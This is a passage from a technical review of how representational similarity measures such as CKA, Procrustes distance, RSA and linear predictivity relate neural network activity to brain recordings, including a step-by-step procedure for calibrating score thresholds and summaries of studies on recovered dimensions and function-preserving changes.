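One counterexample, however it was produced, is enough to refute the claim that a high score guarantees encoding. But the experiment doesn't show how often trained networks fail in this way. To estimate that, a researcher would have to train many networks, select those with high scores, and count how many encode the variable less well than the neurons do.

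*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) removed principal components from the activity of trained networks and found that CKA responded mainly to the loss of the largest ones. This makes it unlikely that CKA's weighting towards large components is specific to optimised noise, though deleting components is also an artificial change.

The thresholds are harder to apply to trained networks. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the optimiser as well as the measure. Data optimised in a different way could reach the same score while encoding the rule better or worse. The threshold of 0.5 for the Mante recordings is therefore the score at which the rule became decodable under one kind of optimisation. A network can score lower and still encode the rule perfectly, like the earlier network whose irrelevant third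 unit reduced its CKA to 0.29.

For some measures, a short calculation gives a threshold that doesn't depend on the path. Let $v$ be the share of the recording's variance that depends on the rule, $\lVert X_{\text{rule}}\rVert_F^2/\lVert X\rVert_F^2$, and suppose the design is balanced. If a linear decoder can find no trace of the rule in the network, the network's average activity must be the same under both rules in every time bin. Its activity then has an inner product of zero with $X_{\text{rule}}$, however one rotates it, so it can match at most the rest of the recording. The highest scores it can reach are

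$$\text{NBS}_{\max}=\sqrt{1-v},\qquad R^2_{\max}=1-v.$$

A network must contain some linearly decodable information about the rule if its NBS exceeds a threshold that depends on how much of the variance the rule accounts for. The threshold is 0.95 if the rule accounts for 10% of the variance and 0.995 if it accounts for 1%. For regression, this applies to the unregularised, pooled score on the data used for fitting. Even a network that scores above the threshold may contain very little information about the rule.

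In many recordings, noise keeps scores too low to provide this guarantee. The neuron-split score of 0.55 for the Mante data corresponds to an NBS of 0.76. A network at that level could lack the rule entirely unless the rule accounted for more than 42% of the variance. With recordings this noisy, researchers need to decode the rule from the network itself, whatever the score.

### Running the experiment on another recording

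The procedure is cheap. Cloos and colleagues ran all the experiments in the first version of their paper in under a day on one graphics card. To find out what a score means for a new recording:

1. **Prepare the recording.** Build the response matrix exactly as for the comparison with the network, and scale it to a total variance of 1. Decode the task variable from it, keeping whole conditions together in each fold. Estimate chance accuracy by shuffling the labels across conditions.

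2. **Fix the measure.** Write down the exact version, including the kernel, any correction for limited data, and whether it takes an arccosine. In the software package by Cloos and colleagues, `similarity.make("netrep/procrustes-dist_angular")` returns the angular Procrustes distance as a particular earlier package computes it. An asterisk in place of `netrep` returns every available implementation, which makes it easy to check that they agree. This function returns a distance, so 0 means a perfect match.

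3. **Optimise noise.** Start from Gaussian noise and raise the score with Adam, saving a copy of $Y$ each time the score rises by about 0.02, and more often above 0.9. Giving $Y$ as many columns as the network has units, instead of one per neuron, makes chance similarity more comparable. For ridge regression, rescale $Y$ to a total variance of 1 inside the score, so that the optimiser can't evade the penalty. Rank-based RSA isn't differentiable and needs a smooth approximation or a different kind of search.

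4. **Decode from every saved copy.** Use the same decoder and folds as in step 1, and plot accuracy against the score. Mark the score at which accuracy reaches $a^*$. If the curve never reaches it, report that no score on this measure was sufficient. Also record how well each copy predicts each principal component, which helps explain a late rise in accuracy.

5. **Repeat with other starting points.** At least ten random starts and two or three step sizes will show how much the threshold depends on the path. Report the range of thresholds.

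6. **Search for the worst case.** Run the optimisation again, but after every step remove the rule from $Y$. To do this in a balanced design, average $Y$ over the conditions under each rule in each time bin, and subtract from every row the difference between its own rule's average and the overall average for that bin. The highest score the optimiser reaches is one that a network can get with no linearly decodable information about the rule. For NBS and unregularised regression, it should agree with the formulas above. The search is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as cross-validated ridge regression.

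7. **Add the reference scores.** Compute the neuron-split baseline over many random splits, the condition-average baseline, and the score of the untrained network. Halving the number of neurons can change a score, so compare the network with the same half-sized groups when judging it against the neuron-split baseline.

Suppose the angular Procrustes threshold is between 0.62 and 0.68, the worst-case search reaches 0.85, the neuron-split baseline is 0.75, and the untrained network scores 0.55. A trained network that scores 0.72 is above the range in which optimised noise came to encode the rule, and most of the way from the untrained network's score to the neuron-split baseline. But it could still lack the rule, because its score is below 0.85. If the worst-case search had reached only 0.70, a score of 0.72 would mean that the network encodes at least a trace of the rule.

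## Checking which response dimensions a model recovers

Networks trained on photographs or videos might avoid the failures that Cloos and colleagues produced with optimised noise. Several groups have examined this by breaking down the scores of real vision networks on recordings from monkeys and people.

### One prediction error, many mixtures of dimensions

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out where the error comes from when a ridge regression predicts neural responses from a network. They divided it among the network's principal components. Let $v_i$ be the network's activity across conditions along component $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be that component's eigenvalue. After training on $p$ conditions, the error as a share of the neural variance is

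$$E(p)=\sum_i e_i,\qquad e_i=W_i\,E_i(p),\qquad W_i=\frac{\lVert X^\top v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

$W_i$ is the share of the neural variance that follows component $i$, and $E_i(p)$ determines how much of that share remains as error. $E_i(p)$ is proportional to $1/(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2$, where $\kappa$ depends on the ridge penalty, the eigenvalues and $p$. The regression therefore needs only a few conditions to learn activity that follows the network's large components, but many more for the small ones.

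Canatar and colleagues then summarised the list of errors with two numbers:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2},\qquad E(p)=R\sqrt D.$$

$D$ is another participation ratio, which measures how many components the error is spread over. Suppose one network has an error of 0.40 on a single component, and another has an error of 0.10 on each of four components. Both have a total error of 0.40, but the first has $R=0.40$ and $D=1$, while the second has $R=0.20$ and $D=4$.

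Across 516 stages of 32 vision networks, the formula's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in measured error for visual area V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and 90% for areas V1 and V2, where the recordings covered only 135 images.

One comparison used two versions of ResNet50, a common image classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Both networks predicted responses in V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex about equally well, but the adversarially trained network's errors were concentrated on fewer components. A benchmark that reports only total error would not show this difference.

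Still, networks with equal errors differed less than Canatar and colleagues had expected. The networks they tested covered a limited range of combinations of $R$ and $D$. Very different combinations are possible in theory but seem to be less common among real vision networks.

This method also can't show which part of the brain's activity a network misses. The components are defined separately for each network, so the third component of one need not correspond to the third component of another. Two networks could have the same $R$ and $D$ but miss different neural dimensions. To compare the networks directly, researchers need to define the dimensions in the brain.

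### Recovering repeatable dimensions

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, using fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They studied seven regions of early and intermediate visual cortex in each hemisphere, which gave 112 sets of responses to predict.

They chose dimensions by how well they repeat from one viewing to the next, where principal component analysis would have chosen them by variance:

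1. Randomly split the repeated responses to each image into two groups, and average each group.
2. Fit a regression that predicts one average from the other, using only a small number of dimensions. Then do the same in the opposite direction.
3. Record the directions in voxel space along which the predicted patterns vary.
4. Repeat this for 20 random splits and average the results.

As with cross-validated distances, splitting the trials reduces the influence of noise. The averaging gives directions $u_j$ with weights $\omega_j$. The weight is 1 for a direction that every fit selects and near 0 for one that the fits rarely select.

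Nakamura and colleagues then predicted the same person's responses from a network or from another person's brain. Let the columns of $Q$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together span all the predicted patterns. The *coverage* of direction $j$ is

$$c_j=\lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2,$$

which is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along $u_j$ and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. A weighted average summarises the first $k$ directions:

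$$C_k=\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j}.$$

For example, if three directions have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and coverages of 1, 0.5 and 0, then $C_1=1$, $C_2=0.81$ and $C_3=0.65$. The recovery score is the average of $C_1$ to $C_{10}$.

When the predictions came from another person's brain, $C_k$ fell from 0.96 for the first direction alone to 0.87 for the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues used these values as the reference for four network architectures. They tested each architecture with random weights and after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy in the table is the average correlation between predicted and measured responses. A typical human brain has a recovery score of about 0.90.

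| Network | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random | Recovery, pretrained | Recovery, random | Range of recovery over four random versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.295 | 0.239 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.64 |
| VGG-16 | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.293 | 0.174 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.52 |

The pretrained network was usually more accurate too. In 29 of the 448 comparisons, however, the pretrained and random versions had accuracies within 0.01 of each other, with an average difference of only 0.0024. In those 29, the pretrained version's recovery score was still 0.149 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.199).

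To judge whether 0.149 is large, Nakamura and colleagues looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third person with about equal accuracy. In 90% of these pairs, the recovery scores differed by less than 0.035. The scores differed by more than that in 23 of the 29 pairs of networks. The pretrained version scored higher in 21 of those pairs and the random version in two.

Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in recovered dimensions by an amount that is large by human standards. But the average gap depends partly on two choices in the analysis. The 29 pairs used one of four sets of random weights, and for two of the architectures that set gave the lowest recovery. Over all 448 comparisons, averaging over the four sets reduced the gap from 0.214 to 0.177.

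The other choice was the number of dimensions in each prediction, which the fitting procedure set separately for each network. Predictions that vary along more dimensions can cover more directions. Relative to a typical brain, pretrained networks scored 0.83 and random ones 0.59. With the number of dimensions fixed at two, the scores were 0.96 and 0.80, so the gap shrank by about a third.

Coverage also doesn't measure prediction accuracy. A network's predictions might vary along $u_j$ but have little relation to the person's responses along that direction. On held-out images, coverage correlated with accuracy along the same directions at 0.83 when the source was another brain, 0.73 for pretrained networks and 0.63 for random ones. High coverage is thus less informative about accuracy for a random network than for a brain.

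### How much the repeatable dimensions include

Choosing dimensions by repeatability rather than variance made a clear difference. Nakamura and colleagues found that the same number of leading principal components from a person's own responses covered only 43% of the weighted repeatable directions, while predictions from another person's brain covered 85%. Much of the variance in fMRI responses therefore lies along directions that are not the most repeatable.

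A small task variable could still be missing from the list. The regression orders directions by how much variance it can predict along them, and the fitting procedure selects the fewest dimensions that do nearly as well as the best fit. The median number was about three, and the first three directions held 89% of the total weight. If the rule in the dots task produced a small but perfectly repeatable signal, the fits might never select its direction. If they did select it in every split, it would get full weight whatever its variance.

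Nakamura and colleagues caution that a high recovery score applies only to the brain region, image set, data preparation and linear readout used, and doesn't show that the network as a whole resembles the brain. They tested only early and intermediate visual cortex. On a second set of 284 synthetic images, the random ViT-B/16 network also had high recovery relative to other brains, so the separation between pretrained and random networks also depends on the images.

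### Predicting the network from the neurons

Recovery scores show which of the brain's dimensions a network can predict, but the network might also have dimensions that the brain lacks. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested this by reversing the regression to predict the network's responses from the brain's.

Muzellec and Kar use *forward predictivity* to mean the ordinary linear prediction of neurons from model units. *Reverse predictivity* measures how well the neurons predict each model unit, so irrelevant activity in the network lowers it. A network with exact copies of the toy brain's two neurons and 98 unrelated units has an average reverse score of 0.02.

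York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the stimuli as 1,320 natural or naturalistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, elephants, faces, apples and cars. The recordings came from macaque inferior temporal cortex. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the results were similar in both directions, but comparisons between monkeys and networks were asymmetric. The neurons could predict some of a network's units, which Muzellec and Kar call "common", but not others, which they call "unique". Reverse predictivity, or how well the neurons predict a network's units, varied with the dimensionality of the network's features, its training objective and its robustness to adversarial images.

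Muzellec and Kar interpret the asymmetry as a genuine mismatch because it was absent between monkeys. But noise could also produce it, while still giving symmetric results between two equally noisy monkeys. As in the neuron-split baseline example, a noise-free model unit correlates at only 0.80 with a neuron if their shared signal makes up 64% of the neuron's variance. In the forward direction, correcting for the neuron's noise raises the score to 1. In the reverse direction, the predicted unit has no noise to correct for, so the score stays at 0.80. Researchers therefore need to correct reverse scores for noise in the neurons used for the prediction.

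Limited recordings pose a similar problem. A few hundred neurons are a small sample of inferior temporal cortex, so a model unit might appear unique only because the electrodes missed the neurons that share its signal. If that is the reason, reverse scores should rise as researchers record more neurons, whereas if the mismatch is real, the scores should level off.

The division into common and unique units also has some relation to behaviour. The conference abstract *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports that the "best" units were more accurate than the "worst" units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart ($p<0.05$). It reports a similar advantage for neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted well. This correlational evidence suggests that the shared dimensions are related to object recognition, but it doesn't show that either the brain or the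 network uses them.

### Judging models against other brains

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose an absolute standard for all such comparisons. Under it, a successful model must differ from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. It must also match the animals' behaviour, because a network that behaves differently can't be a complete model of the animal.

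For a distance $\mathcal M$ between response matrices, the test compares two sets of numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{brain}}=\{\mathcal M(X_i,X_j):i\neq j\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{\mathcal M(Y,X_i)\}.$$

Researchers first correct both sets of distances for noise. The network passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the network's distances are not systematically larger. This comparison also includes stable differences between individuals, whereas an ordinary noise ceiling usually measures how reliably one animal's responses repeat.

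The proposal addresses a real gap because, as Feather and colleagues point out, papers often leave similarity between brains to a supplement. Readers then can't tell whether a model that explains half the reliable variance is poor or predicts the responses about as well as another animal's brain does. By their estimate, models reach about 90% of the between-animal level on commonly used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex and mouse visual cortex. In macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, and in human fMRI responses to sound, the best models are still well below it.

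They also use the standard to defend these models against Malhotra and Bowers's finding that backgrounds account for much of the predictive score. They argue that inferior temporal cortex encodes features unrelated to object category, so a model of that region should reproduce responses to backgrounds too. This is a good defence of the claim that a network resembles the region, but backgrounds still inflate the evidence that both recognise objects in the same way.

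### Why passing would not settle the matter

A network can lack a task variable and still score as well as another brain, because it doesn't have the individual peculiarities that lower the score between two brains. Suppose 80% of each brain's variance is a signal shared by all the brains, and the rest is unrelated to anything in the other brains. The NBS between two brains is then 0.80. A network containing only the shared signal would have an NBS of $\sqrt{0.80}=0.89$ with each brain, so it could lose part of that signal, including a task variable, and still score 0.80.

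Now remove the rule from this network, and suppose the rule accounts for 9% of the shared signal. The NBS becomes

$$\sqrt{0.80\times0.91}=0.85,$$

which is still higher than the score between two brains. In general, if the shared signal has a fraction $c$ of each brain's variance, a network can lack up to $1-c$ of that signal and still match the between-brain NBS. Here it could lack 20%. Feather and colleagues recognise that a model might exceed the between-brain level because it resembles an average brain. Correcting for trial noise wouldn't prevent this if the individual differences are stable.

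Linear predictivity would be stricter in this example, provided the shared and individual signals lie along separate dimensions. One brain would explain 80% of another's variance, while the network without the rule would explain only 73%. Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the researcher and recommend using several. Each measure is a different test, so a network can pass one and fail another.

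The statistical criterion can also be too easy to meet. With three animals and a symmetric measure, there are only three distances between animals and three between the network and the animals. Even if all three network distances are larger, a two-sided rank-sum test gives a $p$-value of 0.10, so it could never reject the network at the usual threshold of 0.05. Requiring that the network's distances not be systematically larger offers some protection, but this is hard to apply with so few animals. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie below that limit.

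Feather and colleagues accept that a model may pass only because the data are too limited to reveal its faults. They recommend measuring how similarity between animals changes as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repetitions. If that similarity is still rising, the between-brain level is an underestimate, and passing is weak evidence.

### Many models at the between-person level

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied the between-brain standard to 47 image and video networks. The fMRI recordings came from ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second video clips. For each of 19 visual regions, they chose each network's best layer on the training clips and scored that layer on 102 other clips.

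Very different networks scored about equally well. The best networks included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos; CLIP, which learns to match images with text; and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. The researchers treated a network as tied with the best if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval, and most regions had several ties.

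This criterion probably overstates the number of real ties. The interval reflects differences between people, which affect all the networks. If one network scores 0.30 for one person and 0.20 for another, and a second scores 0.28 and 0.18, the second is 0.02 worse for both people, but its average is well within the range of the first. Comparing networks within each person would detect such differences.

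With linear predictivity, the best network equalled or exceeded the average score between two people in 13 of the 19 regions. With RSA, no network did so in any region, and the closest reached 86% of the between-person score. The table gives some scores for two of the strongest networks, scaled so that 1 is the between-person level.

| Region | Network | Linear predictivity | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
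| V1 (early visual cortex) | V-JEPA 2 (large) | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| V3A (dorsal stream) | V-JEPA 2 (large) | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| PIT (ventral stream) | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| LO1 (lateral occipital cortex) | CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.33 | 0.62 |

The same network can therefore pass easily with one measure and fail badly with another, partly because regression, unlike RSA, can ignore irrelevant activity.

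Even the passing scores left most of the variance unexplained. In V1, V-JEPA 2 explained 17% of the variance in the test responses, slightly more than another person's brain responses did. Höfling and colleagues also computed a stricter reference by using the average of nine people's responses, which reduces noise and individual differences, to predict the tenth person's.

For example, suppose each person's response has a single dimension, with 40% of the variance shared across people and the rest independent. One person's response would explain 16% of the variance in another's, the average of nine people's responses would explain 34%, and a perfect model of the shared signal would explain 40%. A model that predicts a person's response only as well as another person's response does would thus explain less than half of the variance that a perfect model would. Höfling and colleagues suggest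 that the stricter reference may be a more meaningful target.

### Patterns across regions

To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues compared each one with regions other than the one it was supposed to model. If one person's V1 is used to predict another person's brain, for instance, it should predict V1 better than it predicts higher visual areas. They call the list of scores for all 19 regions an *alignment pattern*:

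$$\alpha_r=\big[\mathcal M(X^{r},Z^{1}),\ \mathcal M(X^{r},Z^{2}),\ \dots,\ \mathcal M(X^{r},Z^{19})\big],$$

where $X^r$ is one person's activity in region $r$, $Z^1$ to $Z^{19}$ are another person's regions, and $\mathcal M$ is either RSA or linear predictivity. For a network, the best layer for region $r$ takes the place of $X^r$. The correlation between two such lists measures how similar the patterns are.

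These patterns were consistent across people. With RSA, a person's pattern correlated with the average of the others' patterns at 0.91 for V1 and at least 0.68 for every region. In six regions, the patterns also resembled the density of anatomical connections, measured in 1,065 other people, more than expected by chance.

No network matched brains on this test, and the networks with the highest scores for a region often did not have the most brain-like patterns. The V-JEPA 2 networks did poorly in most regions. With linear predictivity, the layer that best predicted V1 predicted higher areas about as well. Requiring a network to tie for best on both score and pattern sharply reduced the number of candidates for most regions.

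This is good evidence that a high score for one region doesn't make a network layer a model of that region. But with linear predictivity, the mismatch can come from extra information in the layer. A layer that contained everything in V1, plus features found only in higher areas, would predict V1 perfectly and still have the wrong pattern. So a wrong pattern doesn't imply that the layer lacks anything the region encodes.

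*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) found similar mismatches in a network built to predict responses in mouse visual cortex. The study compared the network's successive stages with the mouse's retina and visual cortex. Responses to different kinds of moving pattern formed clear clusters in the retina but were mixed together in the network's first layer. They separated only later in the network, and its recurrent stage most resembled the visual cortex. The network predicted the final responses well without processing the stimuli in the same order as the mouse.

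### From response dimensions to task variables

All these tests compare dimensions of neural activity, but none identifies the task variables those dimensions carry. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately avoid interpreting individual directions, because several nearly equivalent sets of directions can fit the same data. Höfling and colleagues compare whole regions. Muzellec and Kar come closest by finding a link with object discrimination, but that link concerns overall performance, which many variables could affect.

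If the experiment includes a known task variable, a researcher can use the coverage formula to test it directly. In the dots task, let $d$ be the difference between the brain's average response under the colour rule and its average under the motion rule. The coverage of the rule direction is then

$$c_{\text{rule}}=\frac{\lVert Q^\top d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

In the original toy example, the rule's coverage is 0, although the network explains 90% of the brain's variance.

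Even a coverage of 1 wouldn't show that the network encodes the rule, since the predictions could vary along $d$ for another reason, such as the choice. The researcher also needs to check, on held-out conditions with rule and choice balanced, that the predicted responses differ between the two rules in the same direction as the real ones. If they do, the network's activity must differ between the rules too. A decoder trained on the network's units would detect this difference more directly, but it wouldn't show whether the network's rule signal helps predict the brain's.

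## Testing whether the shared structure does the task

A network can share a rule signal with the brain without using that signal to choose its answers. Researchers have studied how similarity relates to a system's answers mostly by comparing artificial networks with each other, because they can alter every unit and weight in them. Some removed information that a network needs and checked whether the similarity score fell. Others changed a network's activity while keeping its answers the same.

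### Deleting information and watching the score

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, smallest first, from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They then trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to tell from the remaining activity whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone. With no components deleted, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

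A deletion counted as detectable on a given measure once it changed the layer more than retraining the network from different random weights did.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the loss, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

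Projection-weighted CCA detected it soonest, but is also sensitive to differences that hardly affect function. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, it rated their seventh layers as less similar to each other than the seventh layer of one network was to any other layer of that network. Procrustes did reasonably well both at detecting the change and at staying insensitive to differences that hardly affect function.

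Ding and colleagues then asked whether larger distances correlated with larger differences in accuracy across collections of networks. The table gives some of their rank correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth and starting weights | Tone of sentences | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Tone of sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
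| Final stage of training only | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All stages of training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| All stages of training (image classifiers) | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

All three measures track function well when the differences are as large as those between early and late layers, but poorly among networks that share an architecture and training data and differ only in random choices made during training. A researcher choosing between several networks that all solve the dots task is closer to the second case, so similarity on ordinary trials would be a weak guide to which networks fail on unusual ones.

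### Changing the activity and keeping the answers

CKA can also fall a long way when function barely changes, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed. They compare a response matrix with a copy in which some rows have moved together in one direction. As the distance they move grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma},$$

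where $\rho$ is the fraction of rows that stay in place, $m$ is their mean, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the original matrix. A later layer can ignore the shift completely if its weights are at right angles to it.

The toy brain has two neurons, one that follows choice (±3) and one that follows the rule (±1). We can copy it and add a third neuron that fires very strongly under the colour rule and is silent under the motion rule. The formula then gives a CKA of 0.11 between the original and the copy, and NBS falls to 0.32. A decoder can still read both variables perfectly from the copy, and the rule is easier to read than in the original. A network can therefore get a very low score because it encodes the rule more strongly than the brain does.

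A single outlier can have the same effect. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 25, moving one image of average strength far enough lowers CKA from 1 to 0.0005. With 72 conditions, the lower limit is 0.07. Recomputing CKA with each condition left out in turn is therefore worthwhile.

According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to reach CKA values chosen in advance, across several layers, with almost no effect on function. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a simple version of this. The researchers inserted a linear layer into a trained image classifier and penalised the CKA between the activity on either side of it. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. CKA averaged about 0.9 for activity that they had matched between different networks, so by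 this measure the activity on either side of the inserted layer was less similar than the matched activity from different networks.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained with a penalty that gave them low CKA with each other. The models still behaved very similarly, and the gradients of their prediction errors, which show how each model's activity affects its predictions, still had high CKA.

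These experiments all strongly optimize the similarity score. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, also looked at what happens when the score is not optimized. Starting from a trained network, they found directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the outputs. They took a small step in one of those directions, corrected any drift in the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeated the process.

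They applied this to recurrent networks of 64 units that kept three binary memories. Random walks took a network about as far from its starting point, in CKA, as independently trained networks are from each other. Walks steered towards low CKA went much further with less change in the weights. All 131 networks in a set that included both kinds of walk were more than 99.9% accurate. Very dissimilar solutions therefore exist close to an ordinary one in weights, but random walks don't readily reach them.

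Some of these networks functioned differently when conditions changed. One that Huang and colleagues had steered towards low CKA recovered less well when they disturbed its activity, and another gradually lost its memories during long delays. When researchers say that two networks have the same function, they usually mean that the networks gave the same answers on the trials tested.

Qian and Pehlevan also found that networks can solve a task in different ways. Their task was modelled on the dots experiment, and a network must add up one of two noisy inputs depending on a cue. Forty networks trained in the usual way reached nearly the same solution, and a linear decoder could read the rule from them accurately. A network trained to be dissimilar also learned the task, but a linear decoder was less accurate on it, and reading the rule with high accuracy required a nonlinear decoder.

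### One function, many similarity tables

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in a two-layer linear network. Such a network computes

$$\hat y = W_2W_1x .$$

The input weights $W_1$ turn an input $x$ into hidden activity, and the readout weights $W_2$ turn that activity into an answer. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every answer the same.

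There is further freedom when some features of the input don't matter to the task. Let the columns of $X_{\text{in}}$ be the inputs. The hidden activity of any network that solves the task as well as possible then has the form

$$H=Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X_{\text{in}}+\Gamma P_{\text{irr}}X_{\text{in}} .$$

$V^\top X_{\text{in}}$ picks out the combinations of inputs that the task depends on, and $S$ gives the strength of each combination's effect on the correct answer. $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, and it no longer has to be square. The last term adds activity driven by inputs that the task ignores, which $P_{\text{irr}}$ selects. $\Gamma$ can be any matrix that still lets the readout cancel this activity where it interferes. Hidden activity is therefore the task-relevant input in any linear arrangement $Q$ allows, plus almost any activity driven by the other inputs.

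The table of inner products between conditions, $H^\top H$, is therefore nearly arbitrary. For example, Braun and colleagues chose a network's weights so that its hidden activity traced the outline of an elephant, and the network still perfectly solved its task of placing items in a hierarchy.

The two networks described earlier, which represent colour and motion in opposite proportions and have a CKA of only 0.02, could be two such solutions. If both must output colour and motion, each network's readout can undo that network's scaling, so that both compute the same function.

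Identical hidden layers can also serve different functions. If two copies of one of these hidden layers feed different readouts, one for colour and one for motion, every similarity score between the hidden layers is 1, even though the two networks perform different tasks.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that linear predictivity depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Networks that carried irrelevant inputs had more dimensions, so they predicted other networks well, even ones that computed different functions.

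### What pushes networks towards the same table

Trained networks often do resemble each other, so something must narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues examined two kinds of noise. Independent noise added to the inputs raises the expected error by an amount proportional to

$$\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2 .$$

This depends only on the overall function, so it can't favour one hidden layer over another that gives the same answers. Noise in the weights, with its variance suitably scaled in each layer, raises the expected error by an amount that depends on

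$$\lVert W_1X_{\text{in}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

Strong hidden activity amplifies the effect of noise in the readout weights, because those weights multiply the activity. Large readout weights amplify the effect of noise in the input weights, because that noise passes through the readout. The best compromise between these two effects determines the hidden activity up to a rotation, which fixes the whole similarity table. Requiring good generalisation to new data did not narrow the possible hidden activity at all.

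If a network must output colour and motion equally strongly, the most robust solution gives them equal variance in the hidden layer. More generally, the variance of each hidden component in the most robust network is proportional to the square root of the variance it produces in the output. If one component produces a hundredth as much output variance as another, it has a tenth as much variance in the hidden layer. Robustness therefore makes the similarity table depend on the task, but a variable the task requires can still lie in a low-variance dimension.

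To test nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs) to recognise handwritten digits. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive input on unchanged. They then reshaped the network's activity on 1,024 training images until the response matrix looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

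They also made changes that leave a network's function unchanged, such as duplicating units, adding units whose output is unused, or rescaling a unit's input and output weights in opposite directions. All of these changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, but not to noise in the images. Duplication increased sensitivity to weight noise less than the other changes did, because noise partly averages out across copies. The main conclusions of the linear theory therefore held in this network.

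Synapses fluctuate, so brains may well face pressure to resist noise in their weights. Common methods for training networks also favour small weights. Together these could explain why brains and networks come to resemble each other, but a researcher would have to show that both systems are under this pressure before inferring a shared function from a shared similarity table.

### The argument that hard tasks leave little choice

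In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue that networks have little freedom in how they solve a hard task if they don't waste units. A hard task has few solutions compared with an easy one, so two systems that solve the same hard task should resemble each other.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement between two networks. *Weak alignment* means that a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's without losing information. *Strong alignment* means that individual units match one to one, apart from scale.

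Their first theorem is that weak alignment in two adjacent layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one. A ReLU outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so its response changes slope at that point. An invertible linear map can mix units, but it can't remove a change of slope or move it to different inputs. If the networks agree up to a linear map both before and after the ReLUs, their slopes must change at the same inputs, so their units must correspond.

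This works only for units that the task uses, meaning that their slope changes occur within the range of the data and affect the next layer. If solving the task to a given accuracy requires at least $m$ such units in a layer of width $d$, then

$$\text{fraction of matched units}\ \geq\ \frac md .$$

A task that needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100 thus guarantees that 80% of them match.

The second theorem concerns minimal networks, in which no layer contains duplicate or redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, that is enough for the agreement to spread backward, layer by layer, so that the units in each earlier layer match too. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

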